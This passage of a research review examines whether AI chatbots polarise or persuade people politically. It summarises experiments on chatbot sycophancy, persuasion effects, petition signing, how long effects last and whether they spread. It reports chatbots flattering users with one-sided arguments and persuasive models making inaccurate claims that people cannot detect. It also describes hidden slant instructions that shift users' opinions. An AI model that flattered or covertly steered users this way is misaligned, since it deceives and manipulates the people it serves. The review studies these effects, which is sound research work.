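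With four new reasons in favour and only one against, Ana's share would rise to 78%. The effect in this example depends on whether the chatbot's arguments are more one-sided than the user's own. In the experiment, extending the line between the two versions suggests that chatbots would begin to push people's views apart when about 80% of their arguments support the user. This figure is rough, but it is well above the ordinary chatbot's 62%. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

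The main weakness of this evidence is that people have little personal attachment to most of the decisions, and few of those decisions divide the parties. One of the most political concerned a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants also earned a bonus for staying engaged and on topic, so they may have considered the chatbot's arguments more carefully than they would at home.

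### Testing the same thing on politics

Conlon and Schwardmann's measurement, applied to political opinions, could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would record which way people lean, have a random half discuss the issue with a chatbot, and then compare the gap between the two sides in that half with the gap in the other half. A smaller gap among those who used the chatbot would support Burn-Murdoch, and a larger one would support the fear that tailored answers divide people. The control group is essential because people who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time, even without a chatbot.

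*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes close to this test. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and climate, and the rest talked about travel. After the policy discussions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans grew by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap had fallen by 0.31 in earlier events where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another and with experts.

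The overall spread of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the chats, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. A wider spread with an unchanged gap between the parties would mean that people's opinions had moved further apart, but not along party lines. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have prevented the chatbots from narrowing the gap, but they did not test this.

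The six chatbots in the study had very similar effects on people's opinions, even though participants gave them quite different ratings for accuracy and enjoyment. Their effects appeared to differ on one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Burn-Murdoch's contrast between Grok and the others may therefore matter less in real conversations than it did in his simulation. However, the study left out immigration, where the contrast might be larger.

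The best evidence so far shows political opinions neither converging nor dividing after one conversation with an ordinary chatbot. But these studies gave people a chatbot that had no prior information about them. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' answers moved slightly closer to the user's views as conversations went on, so a better test would use people's own chatbots, including the information stored about them.

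### Whether each side has its own chatbot

Even if no chatbot adapts to its users, people could divide if the two parties used chatbots with different views. Current usage patterns limit how large this effect could be. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 8% used Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Suppose that each side made up half the population, all Grok users belonged to one side, and everyone else used a chatbot with the opposite view to Grok's. Grok users would then make up only 16% of their side, and the lasting gap in the earlier two-chatbot illustration would be about a sixth as large as if each side used only its own chatbot.

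The available figures show little sign that Democrats and Republicans favor different chatbots. The market research company EMI-RS reports that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans are familiar with ChatGPT. But these figures measure familiarity rather than use, and they don't rule out a Republican majority among Grok users. Some chatbots are also made for one side. Digital Trends reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that a Washington Post test of political lean included Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab.

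Republicans and Democrats also differ only modestly in their willingness to use chatbots for politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates. Undecided voters, who might be the easiest for a chatbot to influence, were less likely to plan to use one (9%) than people who had chosen a party (15% to 17%).

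Republicans and Democrats may be diverging in their attitudes to AI in general. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. That could lead more Republicans to use chatbots, but it doesn't show that they would choose different ones from Democrats.

### Whether people back away from a chatbot on the other side

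Under the affective-polarisation model, a chatbot that tells everyone the same thing could instead divide people if they see it as an opponent, because one party would move towards it and the other away.

Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular AI models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They found that a small change to the instructions made many models more neutral and that users trusted the neutral versions more. Companies also have a political incentive to make such changes. *AI's Political Architecture* describes them hurrying to show that their models are unbiased while President Trump campaigns against what he calls "woke AI".

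But people can notice a bias without recoiling from it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to a partisan chatbot. Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue that mattered to them, explained their position, and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

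The model makes a clear prediction for two of the four combinations. People should become less committed to their position when an opponent supports it or a friend disagrees with it. But Kim and colleagues found that participants' positions stayed about the same whichever chatbot they talked to.

Their feelings about the parties did change. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party ended with 5.3 points less affective polarisation (about 11% of the starting level) than those whose agreeing chatbot was from their own party. This was mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party (less out-group hate, in the model's terms). A disagreeing chatbot from their own party lowered affective polarisation by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt less warm towards that party (less in-group love).

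After at least four weeks, nearly all of these effects had disappeared, except that people who had heard disagreement from their own party still saw the party as further from their position on the issue.

The experiment is evidence against strong repulsion from partisan chatbots, but it can't rule out weak repulsion. In the model, one more opponent only changes the choices of people who were already close to switching, and these participants may not have been, since they had picked issues they cared about. The chatbot also had instructions to remain civil, which might make any opponent easier to listen to.

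Sycophancy may make repulsion even less likely. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would therefore seem partisan to people who disagreed with it, while one that adapted to each user could seem neutral to everyone.

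## How far chatbots move people, and whether the effect spreads

How far a chatbot moves a population's average opinion depends on four quantities: the share of people who discuss public issues with it, how far a conversation changes their views, how much of that change lasts, and how much of it spreads to people who took no part in the conversations. Multiplying the four gives a rough estimate of the total effect. Estimates of the first three come from surveys and experiments on individuals, but estimates of the fourth still come almost entirely from models.

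### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Many people use chatbots, but far fewer use them for politics. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Roughly four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news.

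Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend heavily on the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites one survey in which 8% of American adults had used AI for this purpose and another in which 40% had. Other polls are closer to the lower figure. In one described in the newsletter anchorchange, 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a voting decision. In the May 2026 poll behind *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of 1,892 registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

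These polls may miss people who read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Six in ten of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues read the AI summaries above search results. But readers can't get into a long argument with a summary, so it probably influences them less than a conversation would.

Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette notes that news use of chatbots is not rising in Britain or the United States, where researchers ran most of the experiments below.

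### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

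The persuasion effect is the difference in average agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It was 11.8 points for the most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and 8.6 points for an August 2024 version. An effect of 10 points means average agreement rose by a tenth of the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

A 200-word persuasive message from a model moved readers about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 41% to 52% further. Giving a model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, so tailored arguments explain little of the effect. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made a much larger difference, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

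*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Randomly chosen online workers moved participants 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The AI models moved them about 13 points. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying their own transcripts and practising against the AI that had beaten them. Afterwards they moved participants 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

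The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. A chatbot's influence therefore need not shrink when it is wrong, which matters for Golub and Jackson's question of whether a crowd agrees on the truth.

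These effects are large, but the participants were paid volunteers, and in the comparison with experts, half of the persuasive conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the conditions that make chatbots most persuasive may be the hardest to reproduce in ordinary life.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

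People may change their answers on a rating scale without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, after an AI had tried to persuade them. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted about something neutral.

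The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguments packed with information about the issue were among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, though they still raised signing by 16 points. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

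In the comparison with experts, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Both experiments show that AI can prompt small actions immediately after a conversation, but not that it can change a vote.

### Chatbots that only answer questions

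Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that has not been instructed to persuade them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. Some models had instructions to argue for one side and others had none. Across both kinds of conversation, voters moved 3.5 points towards the model's own measured position. The instructed models accounted for all of this movement, shifting people over 10 points further than the others did.

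The researchers detected no effect from the models without instructions, and their results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, reported effects of up to 5 points "even in information-seeking contexts". The revision removes what looked like some of the best evidence that ordinary chatbots spread their own politics.

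Other experiments show that a chatbot can change people's opinions without openly arguing with them. PsyPost reports that University of Washington researchers gave ChatGPT hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat". The 299 participants, split almost equally between Republicans and Democrats according to GeekWire, asked it about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage. Their opinions tended to move toward the hidden slant.

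In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Chatbots that framed the subject around particular values led people to set different budgets than a neutral chatbot did. But as in the Washington experiment, someone had chosen the chatbots' slant.

The best evidence against the null result is an experiment described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). Chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. The changes were subtle, according to Dolan (2026), and occurred even when the summaries were factually accurate.

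These results can all be true. A chatbot with no instructions may lean in opposite directions on different questions, and many of its answers may lean too little to matter. The effects are probably largest where people know least. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found voters using chatbots for such questions, including minor races that get little news coverage. The effect on a local election could therefore be larger, even if the average effect on well-known policy issues is close to zero.

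In the models, β is the weight people give the chatbot, and its value depends heavily on whether the chatbot was told to persuade. If someone's agreement starts at 50 and a chatbot arguing for 100 moves it 12 points, it has gone 24% of the way, so β is 0.24 for that conversation. Burn-Murdoch's assumption of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for a chatbot told to persuade. For a chatbot with no such instructions, β may be too small to measure.

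### What remains after a month, and after ten

In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The comparison with experts has a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the time participants received a new bonus, about four and a half months later.

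Persuasion doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, 12.9 points would shrink to 0.13 after five months and to practically nothing after ten. Most of the change seems to disappear quickly, while a small part persists. But the two follow-ups used different models and issues, so their results aren't points on a single curve.

People can also talk to a chatbot more than once. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total effect eventually alternates between about 17 points just after a conversation and 7 just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, though by then the person has probably heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future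 research.

### Whether the effect reaches other people

In the averaging models, a chatbot's effect on average opinion often doesn't grow when its users talk to their friends. Suppose 100 people have equally many contacts, and a chatbot moves ten of them up by 10 points. The average rises by 1 point. If everyone then talks and updates by DeGroot averaging, all 100 end up 1 point higher than they would have without the chatbot. The ten influence the others but are also pulled back by them, so the average is still only 1 point higher.

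The average rises further if the chatbot's users are better connected than other people. If the ten have twice the average number of contacts, they have twice the influence, and the final shift is 2 points. Something like this is plausible, because the Reuters Institute found that 18% of the keenest news followers get news from chatbots, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. Keen followers may also talk about politics more, but the survey doesn't show how many people listen to them.

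In Watts and Dodds's threshold model, a change either dies out or reaches a large part of the population, so no fixed multiplier describes how far it spreads.

Two experiments from 2026 come closest to testing spread on real people. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* filled a five-by-five grid with statements for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position, read the neighbours' latest statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. One network used 200 people. In another, 100 people took half the turns and the model Grok 4 Fast took the rest.

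Opinions ended up closer together in the mixed network than in the human one. The spread of statements, measured from 0 (all on the same side) to 1 (evenly split between two sides), fell from nearly 1 to 0.45 in the human network and to 0.20 in the mixed one. Statements denying the claim disappeared from the mixed network.

The human and mixed networks each ran only once, so the gap between them may not show that a chatbot helped people agree. The researchers also ran 21 networks of only Grok agents, which averaged 0.36. Their margin of error implies that individual runs typically differed from this average by about 0.3, which is more than the gap between the human and mixed networks. If human networks vary nearly as much, chance could easily explain that gap.

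The experiment also couldn't record anyone changing their mind, because participants stated what the group would probably accept, not what they believed, and each took part only once. When the researchers told Grok agents to give their own opinions instead, the final spread was 0.57. The instruction to find common ground therefore produced part of the agreement, at least among the agents.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a human partner. The chatbot, which ran GPT-3.5, either opposed the participant, agreed with them or gave both sides.

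The opposing chatbot led 59% of participants to change their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced one. But 33% changed after talking to a chatbot that always agreed with them, which suggests that many had no firm position to begin with.

The more relevant effect here was on the second conversation. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with their human partner in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Talking to a chatbot may therefore affect how readily people give way to one another, an effect that none of the models in the earlier sections include. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 502 exchanges among only 83 people, who may have agreed out of politeness without being persuaded.

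The experiment also could not show whether participants passed on what the chatbot had told them. The human partner was a research assistant who followed a script, disagreeing at first and then moving towards a consensus whatever the participant said. To test for onward persuasion, the experiment would have needed a partner who was free to change their mind, and to measure that partner's opinion before and after.

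A direct test of whether the effect spreads would randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot and later survey their friends or families, who had not talked to it. This would also help explain why the effect fades. Suppose a participant's opinion moves 10 points, but a month later it is only 4 points from where it started. She may have forgotten the arguments, or she and her friends may have moved toward each other's views. In the second case, part of the effect has spread to her friends, and researchers would miss it if they surveyed only participants.

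### A rough calculation

The table gives low and high values for the effect of one conversation per person on a single issue.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who have the conversation | 8% | 40% |
| Immediate effect on them | 1 point | 12 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% (after 5 to 10 months) | 40% (after a month) |
| Multiplier for spread to others | 1 | 2 |
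| Shift in the population's average opinion | 0.01 points | 3.8 points |

The low estimate is 0.08 × 1 × 0.15 × 1, and the high one is 0.40 × 12 × 0.40 × 2, about 320 times as large. Even the low estimate may be too high, since an immediate effect of zero would also fit the evidence on chatbots without instructions. The shares of people are probably too high as well, because they count anyone who has used AI for election information, and few of those people will have discussed the same issue.

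A shift of 3.8 points could decide a close vote. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved up by 3.8 points, 3.8% of people would cross the midpoint. But the high estimate applies the effect of chatbots instructed to persuade to the 40% of people who consult chatbots. Those people normally use ordinary chatbots, while chatbots instructed to persuade are mostly found in experiments and campaigns.

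With an immediate effect of 1 point and everything else at its high value, the shift is only 0.3 points. A campaign's chatbot with an effect of 12 points that reached 1% of people would produce a shift of 0.1 points. A shift close to 3.8 points would require a company to instruct a very popular chatbot to argue for one side, and people to keep talking to it. The episodes with Grok show that such an instruction is easy to add, and suggest that users would quickly notice a crude one.

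The multiplier for spread has the weakest evidence of the four because it has not been measured. The value of 2 assumes that users have twice as many contacts as other people, and a threshold model could give a far larger number or one close to zero. Exposure and immediate effects have been measured, but the estimates vary. Surveys disagree about exposure mainly because they ask different questions, and immediate effects differ largely depending on whether the chatbot was instructed to persuade.

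### Who moves, and in which direction

None of these estimates shows whether a population becomes more polarised. Suppose half the population is at 30 and the other half at 70, so the average is 50 and the gap between the halves is 40. If everyone moves up 2 points, the average rises by 2 and the gap stays at 40. The average also rises by 2 if only the lower half moves up 4 points, which narrows the gap to 36, or if only the upper half does, which widens it to 44. A chatbot that pushed the lower half down 10 points and the upper half up 10 would widen the gap to 60 without changing the average.

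The outcome therefore depends on how each side responds. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. If only those voters had talked to it, the two sides would have ended up closer together. In the comparison with experts, 48% of participants who had opposed the AI's position supported it immediately after the conversation, which also suggests that AI can persuade people on the opposing side.

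Aldahoul and colleagues found that people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. A chatbot that argued the same side to everyone could therefore widen the gap between the parties while moving both in the same direction. For example, if the parties' average positions were 70 and 30, and the chatbot moved the first up by 5 points and the second up by 2, the gap would grow from 40 to 43.

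The people whose opinions a chatbot changes can also differ from the people it moves to act. In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it produced signatures mostly among people who already did. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to make its supporters more active without winning over any opponents. A survey of opinions would show little change, though each side would see more of its opponents' petitions.

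Personalised answers could push supporters of different parties further apart while leaving average opinion almost unchanged. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with and without the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on what it has stored about the user. With memory on, the answers leaned further towards the user's own party, but by less than 0.1 points on a scale from −3 to 3. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. The audit did not measure users' opinions.
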